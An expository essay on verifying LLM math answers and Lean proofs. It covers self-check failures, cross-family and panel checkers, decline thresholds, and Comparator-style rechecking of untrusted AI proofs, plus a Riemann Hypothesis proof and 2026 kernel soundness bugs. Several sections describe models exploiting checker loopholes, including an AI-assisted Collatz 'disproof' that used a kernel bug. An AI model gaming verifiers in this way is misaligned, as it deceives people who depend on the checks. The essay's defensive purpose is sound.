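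Agreement can also come from memorization. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang, ICML 2026) reports that signals based on agreement seemed to work on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but collapsed on problems published after the solver's training data ended. The solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word.

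Memory also inflates the reliability r. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, into templates that a program can fill with new values. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.46% on the originals to 70.25% on the new versions, and every model did worse. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the same problem for a 12-sided polygon, because it mishandled a case that the octagon's solution doesn't need. A user's own question is usually more like the new versions than the originals.

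Checking for agreement compares only final answers, so agreement is no evidence that the argument is sound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found right answers with faulty reasoning across different models and datasets, and drawing more samples did not fix the problem. This matters a great deal to someone who needs a proof, though it may not matter to someone who only needs a number.

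### A model that checks its own work

Alwani and Wang also tested having one model write both a solution and the assertions that check it. On MATH-500, this self-check had a false acceptance rate of 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% at the easiest level to 30.8% at the hardest. They attribute this to mistakes in the solution carrying over into the tests. For example, a model that uses whole-number division to work out the €109 restaurant bill might use the same division in its test, which would then accept the wrong answer of ten people.

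Their abstract does not define the rate's denominator, which changes what the figures mean for a user:

| Level | If the rate is a share of wrong answers | If it is a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of MATH-500 | About 3.6% of accepted answers are wrong, for a solver that is right 80% of the time | 13.8% of accepted answers are wrong |
| Hardest level | About 43% are wrong, for a solver that is right 30% of the time | 30.8% are wrong |

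The middle column also assumes that the check accepts 95% of right answers. On either reading, a self-check that does fairly well on average is a poor guide for the hardest questions. The solver was small and old by 2026 standards, so current models may do better, but the same mechanism still appears in their work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions in which models wrote engineering programs and their own tests. In 71 of them, the program and the calculation used to test it shared an error or an unchecked assumption. For instance, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and then used the same misreading to calculate the expected test results.

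*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after accounting for lenient checkers and for errors that are hard for any checker to detect. Each checker judged wrong answers from all six models in the study without being told which model had written which. The questions concerned medical images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to mathematics, but I expect the direction to.

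An AI system can even approve more of its own answers as they get less accurate. *VOUCH for Mathematical Reasoning* used adversarial prompts on school-level problems. Accuracy fell by up to 28 percentage points, while the share of answers that passed the self-check rose by up to 11.6 points. Voting among five samples had the same fault.

Letting a model check its own work can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the checking run can have information that the solving run lacked. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, focus on one claim, or follow a checklist that people compiled from earlier failures. These methods should help with slips, but they help much less with a misconception that every attempt shares, unless the checklist mentions it.

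Models have difficulty choosing among their own attempts for the same reason. *The Self-Verification Cliff* gave models eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems, but when it had to pick an attempt using its own judgement, it was right on only 41.9%, a difference of 11 problems.

### A checker that never sees the solution

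If the problem is shared errors, the natural remedy is a checker that makes different ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared models checking their own answers, those of models in the same family, and those of models in other families, and found that checking across families was especially effective. Post-training made models less able to improve their own answers by checking them, but it made checking across families more useful.

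Alwani and Wang go further by having a large model from a different family write a short program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. This model reads the problem but not the solution, so the solver's reasoning can't influence the program. The program uses SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, and runs in isolation from the rest of the system. For the restaurant bill, it could test that eleven people pay at most €10 each and that ten people pay more. To remove the remaining false acceptances, Alwani and Wang also use an adversarial filter, which needs no answer key, and require several such programs to agree.

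On 498 problems from MATH-500, the system accepted 171 answers and declined the other two-thirds. All 171 were correct, but the true error rate could still be as high as 2.1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A stricter version used programs from models by Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. It accepted 69 of 175 answers, also all correct.

On the 2025 AIME and a set of 125 other competition problems, all newer than the solver's training data, the system accepted only 3–12% of answers, and these were still right. An oracle should fail this way, becoming less useful on unfamiliar problems without its accepted answers becoming noticeably less trustworthy. But the evidence is thin, because 12% of 125 is only 15 answers, and even 15 right answers out of 15 are compatible with an error rate of 22%.

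The method also works only when a short program can test the answer, so it doesn't help with a request like "prove that every such map has an inverse". Two models of different families can also misinterpret an ambiguous question in the same way, since they were trained on much of the same text.

Programs can also help while a model is solving a problem. In *SymCode* (2026), models solved problems by writing SymPy code, which raised accuracy by up to 13.6 percentage points and exposed hidden gaps in reasoning as programming errors. But adding a symbolic checker doesn't always improve a system. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes one that split each problem into parts, solved them, checked them with SymPy and combined the results. It got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, and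 the main fault was in how the model had split up the problems. The test was also too easy to show a benefit, because the model alone had no errors to fix.

### A panel with different jobs

Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, tested a panel of models called AEGIS-D on 195 candidate answers to 58 olympiad-level problems. Cheng and colleagues, who include three of the same people, describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each problem had one right candidate and two or three wrong ones.

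Five agents each had a different job:

- check the algebra and the formal consistency
- check whether the theorems apply
- solve the problem independently
- test boundary cases and claims that something is the best possible
- recompute the result numerically or symbolically

In each of up to five rounds, the agents had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check. The panel accepted an answer only if at least three agents reported evidence that it was right, not just that they had found no mistake.

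| Average of three runs | One judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 (18%) | 3.0 (2%) |
| Right answers accepted, of 58 | 30.3 (52%) | 37.0 (64%) |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |

The last row depends on the test set, in which only 30% of the candidates were right. If the solver were right 80% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the formula would give about 92% for the single judge and 99% for the panel.

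The improvement is surprisingly large given that all five agents were GPT-5.2, according to Cheng and colleagues, and repeated checks by one model can share the same errors. Part of the improvement must come from extra checking, since the panel made up to 25 calls for each answer and the single judge made one. But when Sun and colleagues accounted for repeated checking, most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances came from giving the agents different jobs and demanding positive evidence. So some of the errors that a model repeats seem to depend on its instructions, and a new instruction can expose them. The panel still rejected 21 of the 58 right answers, sometimes because an agent raised a mistaken mathematical objection.

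Debate without such structure may be worse than no debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of a model that reviewed their own answers alone did better than copies that discussed their answers over three rounds. When all the models on a panel have the same job and see each other's answers, they can easily converge on a shared mistake.

### Graders of proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare or recompute, so the checker has to grade the argument itself. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs marked by human experts. A model is given only the problem and the proof, and classifies the proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 54.0%.

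The same team built an automatic grader whose marks had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with those of human experts, where 1 is the maximum. This is compatible with the 54% figure for two reasons. First, the automatic grader also received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Second, the correlation compares each model's average mark over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs can cancel. For example, if a grader gives full marks to one worthless proof and none to one perfect proof, the average is unaffected. Errors that cancel are acceptable when ranking models, but an oracle has to decide about one proof at a time. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checking.

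Nearly correct proofs are particularly hard to grade. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that this grader marked 98 "almost correct" proofs as correct. A replacement grader, which another AI system found by automated search, marked only 70 as correct, but the share of correct proofs it recognised was also 6 percentage points lower.

Newer models are better graders, though still far from safe on their own. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on three collections of olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. Two graders with the same balanced accuracy of 88% can differ greatly in how often the proofs they accept are flawed. If 30% of the proofs are correct and a grader accepts 98% of the correct ones and 22% of the flawed ones, about 34% of the proofs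 it accepts are flawed. For a grader that accepts 78% of the correct ones and 2% of the flawed ones, the figure is about 6%.

The instructions given to the grader can change which kind of error it tends to make. A strict prompt that required step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. But with the same prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. This could make the strict prompt the better choice for an oracle that may decline to answer, although Naik and colleagues treat its effect mainly as a failure.

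They also found two common ways in which graders miss errors: repeating the faulty reasoning and endorsing it, or silently supplying a missing step. One of their prompts makes use of the second habit by having the model repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. No single prompt caught every error, so they combined twelve judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight judgements were favourable. On one collection, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%.

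Overall agreement with human graders can also be misleading. In the data used by *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), only about 30% of the proofs passed, so a grader that failed every proof would agree with the humans 71.5% of the time. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which includes doctoral-level problems, found that leading models miss critical errors, and that the models best at writing proofs aren't necessarily the best at checking them.

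Human marks vary as well. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts, marking on a scale from 0 to 7, gave the same mark in 58% of cases and marks within one point of each other in 85%. So a model that differs from one expert by a point has not necessarily made a mistake, although one point can decide whether a solution passes or fails. None of the 20 models tested matched the experts' level of agreement.

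### When to decline

Most of these signals produce a score, such as the number of favourable judgements out of twelve. The builder has to choose the lowest score at which the oracle will answer, which depends first on what errors cost. If a wrong answer has probability p and costs W, and declining costs D, then answering is worthwhile when p × W is less than D. For a calculation where a mistake costs €5,000 and a human expert charges €50 to do it instead, the oracle should answer only if the probability of a wrong answer is below 1%.

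The builder then needs past questions with known answers, to see how the score relates to the risk. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and five checks per answer:

| Favourable checks | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong if the oracle accepts this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 180 | 12 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 90 | 24 | 5.5% |
| 0–2 | 60 | 210 | 25% |

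If the user tolerates 3% errors, a careful builder would require all five checks to be favourable and decline the 192 answers that got four. Among the 616 answers with at least four favourable checks, 16 were wrong. That is 2.6%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 3.9%. With all five checks, the upper limit is about 2.1%. A careful builder would also choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the risk on another, since a threshold may look best on the first set by chance.

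*LEC* (2025) limits the expected number of accepted wrong answers to at most α times the expected number of accepted answers, where α is the largest acceptable share of errors. Equivalently, if each accepted wrong answer scores −(1 − α) and each accepted right answer scores α, the expected total must not be negative. At α = 3%, about 32 accepted right answers offset one accepted wrong answer.

A stricter threshold can cause many more correct answers to be rejected. To check a program's answer to a new problem, Cheng and colleagues showed a model that answer twice and altered versions of it three times, in random order, and asked for a verdict each time. On 50 test items, requiring four correct verdicts out of five led to one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised the false rejections to 14.

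To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, the builder needs 299 accepted answers with no errors. Labelling them is slow if the answers are long. Grading the steps in 200 model answers for *Hard2Verify* (2025) took more than 500 hours of human work.

The result holds only for questions like those in the sample. In the invented example, 80% of right answers and 6.4% of wrong ones get four or more favourable checks and are accepted. If users start asking harder questions and the solver is right only 30% of the time, the share of errors among accepted answers rises from 2.6% to about 16%, even if the checker works as well as before, and it would probably work less well. An oracle should therefore record how often it declines, because a sudden change suggests that the questions have changed and the threshold needs a new test.

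A new version of the checker also needs a new threshold. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same proofs an average of 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a 0-to-7 scale, and that human marks were closer to the newer model's scores. In the same tests, grading repeatedly with a small model removed much of its random error, and combining it with a less similar grader further improved agreement with humans.

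### Errors in the answer key

All of these measurements assume that somebody knows the right answers. Epoch AI, which maintains the FrontierMath collection of very hard problems, says its June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists had written these problems, and many laboratories had used them to compare models.

A few errors in the answer key can greatly inflate a checker's measured false acceptance rate. Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the key is wrong for 2% of questions. Then 18 right answers count as wrong, along with the 100 that are actually wrong. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones accepts about 17 of the 18 and 5 of the 100. Its measured false acceptance rate is 22 out of 118, or about 19%, although the true rate is 5%. The distortion grows as the solver improves, because a larger share of the answers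 counted as wrong are actually right.

An answer key computed by a program can still be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had a model write harder versions of existing problems and programs to compute the answers. Experts at first accepted only 75.4% of the results, because some programs mishandled boundary cases and some questions could be read two ways while the program computed only one answer. After repairs, 95.1% were usable. By contrast, the experts accepted all 220 audited problems from the sets that kept the original calculation, where each program first had to reproduce a known answer.

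Matching a model's answer to the answer key can introduce further errors, because the same value can be written in many forms. On olympiad problems with short answers, Luong and colleagues' automatic matcher wrongly accepted 1 of 275 answers and wrongly rejected 8 of 525. Earlier models did worse on university mathematics. In *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024), the best judge reached an F1 score of only 80%, even when given the correct answer.

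A disagreement is worth a person's time when several unrelated checkers accept an answer that the key marks as wrong. The builder will find either a mistake that the checkers share or an error in the key, and correcting the key improves every later measurement.

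## Running a proof checker on a proof from an untrusted source

Every judge of proofs written in prose sometimes accepts a faulty one. If an oracle writes its proof in Lean instead, a kernel can check every step. If a sound kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, by the rules of Lean's logic.

The kernel checks a *proof term*, which is data that spells out the whole argument. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the proof term applies this function to something that does not prove A, the kernel rejects the term.

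Users rarely see the proof term, though. They see a file and a message on a screen, and whoever wrote the file may have influenced both. The theorem might depend on an axiom the user hasn't noticed. The file might give a familiar symbol a new meaning, or contain code that tampers with the check.

The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends stricter checks for less trusted authors. It calls a proof attempt honest if the author is trying to write a valid proof, even if the code has bugs. It calls code malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group.

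A model that keeps submitting attempts until one passes is searching for anything the check accepts, and a loophole may be easier to find than a proof. This can happen even if nobody asks the model to look for loopholes, although Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

### Check marks and axioms

The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. Building the file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Both rule out gaps in the proof of that theorem and accidental bugs in the tactics that produced it, but not gaps in the earlier results that the theorem uses.

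Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which it accepts as a proof of any statement, so that people can work on a long proof one part at a time. Here is a file that uses it to "prove" that 2⁶¹ − 1, which is prime, is a product of two smaller numbers:

```
theorem helper : 3 * 5 = 2^61 - 1 := sorry

theorem splits : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^61 - 1 :=
  ⟨3, 5, by decide, by decide, helper⟩
```

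Both theorems are false, but `splits` still gets its check marks. The kernel has made no mistake, because `splits` does follow from `helper`. Lean warns about the `sorry` in `helper`, but a user could easily miss the warning if `helper` were in one of a thousand imported files.

The next check finds the placeholder wherever it is. The user adds the line `#print axioms splits`, and Lean lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so that name appears in the list. For a complete proof, the list should contain at most three names:

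- `propext`, by which two propositions that imply each other are equal
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection that has one
- `Quot.sound`, which makes objects equal once a definition has grouped them together, as 1/2 and 2/4 are when one constructs the fractions

If the author had declared `helper` as an axiom, its name would appear in the list too. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, teaches students to use the list to distinguish a real proof from a conditional theorem. However, the list shows only assumptions declared as axioms. If `splits` had 3 × 5 = 2⁶¹ − 1 as a hypothesis, the list would not show it, and the user would have to notice it in the statement. The user must also trust that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest.

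The list of axioms that Lean prints for a theorem can change even when the proof file doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers for which Lean 4.35.0 prints two of the standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 prints all three. The newer release finds a different proof of a basic fact that the theorem uses. An oracle that permitted only the original two axioms would start rejecting the theorem after an upgrade, although the theorem's meaning had not changed.

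### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Some proofs contain a long calculation, such as checking a million cases. The kernel can do this by applying the definitions step by step, but that may be very slow. With `decide +native`, Lean instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom.

The user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the compiler is much more complicated. They also have to trust any fast replacement that a library has attached to a slow definition, because Lean does not require a proof that the two agree.

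Suppose a library defines primality correctly but attaches a fast test that wrongly returns "composite" for 2⁶¹ − 1. A proof could use the fast test to obtain an axiom that the number is composite. The kernel could also verify an ordinary proof that the number is prime. These two results contradict each other, so any statement could be proved from them.

The Lean Language Reference describes compiled calculation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`, where the extra code that users must trust is fixed and vetted. Independent kernels can't confirm even these steps, because they don't have Lean's compiler. Up to version 4.28, all such calculations shared one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so users can see which results in a proof come from compiled code.

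An oracle can reject all of them by permitting only the three standard axioms, but some calculations will then take too long. `decide +kernel` is a compromise that leaves the calculation to the kernel and adds no axiom.

### Rechecking the stored proof

When Lean builds a project, it stores the results in compiled files. Code that runs during the build can use low-level functions to add a theorem to these files without the kernel checking it. The list of axioms may show nothing unusual for such a theorem.

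To catch this, the user builds the project and runs `lean4checker --fresh` on the module that contains the theorem. The program reads the stored definitions and proofs and sends them through the kernel again. This also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel.

The recheck has weaknesses against a determined attacker. First, the program assumes that the compiled files have a valid structure, and an attacker could craft one that doesn't. Second, the build itself runs the author's code. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project can spoil the verification or destroy files, since Lean is a general-purpose programming language. Once such code has taken over the computer, no later check on that computer can be trusted.

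Third, a file can define its own notation. The file containing `splits` could make `2^61 - 1` stand for 15 and then give a valid proof of `helper`. The check marks would appear, the axiom list would be clean and the recheck would succeed, because the kernel would have a correct proof that 15 is a product of two smaller numbers. Only the displayed text would be misleading, because it would appear to be about the actual number 2^61 - 1.

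### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Comparator, the program with the "definition holes" described earlier, deals with all three weaknesses. The user writes the statement in a file of their own, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```
theorem composite : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^67 - 1 := sorry
```

The oracle submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof:

```
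theorem composite : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^67 - 1 :=
  ⟨193707721, 761838257287, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

Nobody needs a proof assistant for this example, since one multiplication would do, but the procedure is the same for a proof of any length. A short configuration file gives the theorem's name and the permitted axioms. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator then takes these steps:

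1. It builds the user's file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where the build can read the disk but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
2. It converts the compiled result into an export, which contains only data and no code to run. This also happens in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way.
4. It compares the exports. Every definition that the statement of `composite` uses must be the same in both.
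5. It checks that the submitted proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It runs the exported submission through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda, a kernel that other people wrote independently in Rust.

A submission that gave `2^67 - 1` a new meaning would fail at step 4, a proof with a placeholder at step 5, and a theorem that had bypassed the kernel at step 6. The last three steps run outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can no longer interfere. Comparator does not load the compiled files itself, because Lean copies them straight into memory and a maliciously crafted file could attack the program that reads it.

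The result depends on several assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the statement file, everything it imports and the project's build settings.
- The user has not already compiled the submission.
- The sandbox works, the submission does not escape from it, and the user is not running Comparator with administrator rights.
- At least one of the kernels used is correct.

The Lean Language Reference adds that Lean's logic must be sound, that Comparator's code must work, and that the statement must mean what the user intended. The sandbox depends on the operating system and hardware.

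A user can easily break the second assumption by accident. Opening the submission in a Lean editor runs its code, which could change the trusted file. The sandbox isn't perfect either, and the documentation includes a workaround for a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 will fix. A user who doesn't want to rely on the sandbox can build the submission on another machine and copy over the compiled project.

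According to the manual, Comparator is necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes or proofs from an unaligned AI. But an oracle that passes on unreviewed proofs from a language model already fits the manual's description of a malicious source. Since the whole procedure runs automatically, it makes sense to use Comparator by default.

Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, wants every user to run external checks routinely. De Moura explains that Lean 4.35.0 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, and that the option `--paranoid` adds the other kernels. This is convenient for people checking their own work, but anyone checking somebody else's proof still needs to compare the theorem with a trusted statement.

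### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually hard test of this procedure because there was no paper to referee. On 20 November 2026 he published only a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the files found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

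Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed in the Xena post about OpenAI's papers four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* summarises them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

These questions can expose problems that kernels can't detect. When Artificial Wasteland applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages, six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled under the newest release, and thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

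The Lean and Mathlib communities used the same four questions as criteria in their statement of 21 November. Mathlib's vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis met the first. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The definition also excludes 1 because Lean has to assign the zeta function a value there, although it has none in ordinary mathematics.

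Alpöge's main file also contains four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The communities certified only the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier notes that the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" often covers broader families of functions than these four theorems do.

On the second criterion, dozens of people reported that they had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Sutherland's build finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Maier reported that a later build in a sandbox with no network access produced an identical export. This mattered because the earlier builds had run 17 million lines of unreviewed code, which might have altered its own output.

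For the third criterion, volunteers stated the Riemann Hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche, a newer checker with its own comparison mode, both found that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. The copy of Mathlib used with the proof could still have hidden a changed definition of the zeta function. Sutherland ruled this out with a byte-for-byte comparison of 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries.

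Checking that the proof was valid took the most computing. Sutherland's log for 20 November records four complete runs:

| Checker | What it read | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, run by `leanchecker` | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | About 18:17 |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted it in 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche | Export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
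| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | About 21:55 |

Five modules containing `decide +kernel` calculations at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof, because they didn't support one of the types in it. An oracle has to record such an outcome separately from a rejection, since a checker that can't process a proof hasn't found an error in it.

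The proof's list of axioms contained only the three standard ones, and the files declared no new axioms. The list was stronger evidence than the volunteers' text search for the word "sorry", because code can insert a placeholder without that word appearing in the file.

Rubinstein repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By 21 November he had compiled all the modules, listed the axioms, replayed every module through Lean's kernel and run nanoda, with no errors. His nanoda run covered 1,484,729 declarations, about 1% more than the con-leche count in Sutherland's log, perhaps because the two programs count differently.

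Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an AI system from the same family that found the proof also helped to test it. Readers do not have to rely on the AI's report of the results, because Sutherland published the exported proof with its digital fingerprints and logs, Rubinstein published his scripts, and other people reproduced the results. Otherwise, the AI's role in the checks would be a serious objection.

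The communities' statement that Lean's official kernel had checked the exported proof is harder to reconcile with the other records. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, neither the official kernel's runs on the export nor the kernel stages of the main Comparator run had a verdict. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. By that morning, though, the official kernel had accepted the compiled files and other kernels had accepted the export, so the missing verdicts were more a gap in the procedure than a reason to doubt the theorem.

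He had good reason to be strict about it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown Lean's blue check marks beside a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug that allowed this affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof was built for.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof with the same five statements. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran the complete Comparator procedure on it, and all six kernels had accepted it after five hours. His cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on two machines. Because the statements are identical, a valid shorter proof establishes the theorems regardless of how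 the remaining runs on the original turned out.

Length will be a problem for other proofs. The original export is 61.6 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimates that running Comparator on it needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura writes that one existing Lean project has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says external kernels can't handle projects of that size with the current approach and would need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

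### Mathematicians and the Clay Institute

Mathematicians who have commented seem to accept the result, but they don't yet understand it. Maier reports that Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at "approximately zero". Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him. But he added that he still has to work to understand it.

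According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument for the hypothesis "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In August, Anthropic had reported a proof by Claude that more than 66% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that mathematicians read and condensed that proof, and reviewers probed it for gaps. The November proof of the full hypothesis went to the proof checkers' kernels without a readable version.

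Rubinstein has begun writing one with the help of several AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November covers only the zeta function. The draft reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen other claims and fully proves none of them.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians have generally accepted it and at least two years have passed since publication. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until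 formal verification was complete.

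## Faults in the proof checker itself

A kernel makes the final check of every Lean proof, and like any program, it can have bugs. A *soundness bug* lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough for the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal, and the kernel would accept both 11 and 5,000 as the number of people needed to split the €109 bill. Contradictions have the same effect outside arithmetic. If the kernel has accepted both a statement P and its negation, anyone can prove an unrelated statement Q. "P or Q" follows from P, and the negation of P rules out P, which leaves Q. In Lean, getting from `False` to any other statement takes one line.

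A soundness bug affects only proofs that use it, so a kernel can check every theorem in Mathlib correctly and still accept a proof of a false statement. Its false acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on who writes the proofs. An honest author would trigger the bug only by accident, while an author who knows how to trigger it can get any false statement accepted.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

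The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

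The fault was in the kernel's handling of *inductive types*, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. When one such type appears inside the definition of another, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that its objects never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it. Lean's ordinary front end does check this value, so only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel can exploit the bug.

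The independent kernel nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, but an outdated version wrongly accepted it, and so accepted the disproof as well. That version had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract one part of a compound object. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesized that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. If the model did use the report, the case shows a risk of fixing bugs in public, because an attacker can learn from each report how to fool everyone who has not yet updated.

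Comparator would not have caught the disproof if it had used only Lean's kernel. The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), confirms that the bug can be exploited through Comparator and recommends updating nanoda too. With the current version of nanoda as a second kernel, Comparator would have rejected the disproof.

Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could also find the cheating. The malformed definition causes an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written out as ordinary Lean source. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes how Kumar used the disproof to help launch his company, which uses a verified proof checker called Candle.

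### The other bugs of 2026

The Collatz case was one of several in a few months, and AI models helped to find many of them.

| Fault | Where it was | Would Comparator have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables in some definitions (fixed in Lean 4.32.1, 22 July) | Lean's kernel | Yes |
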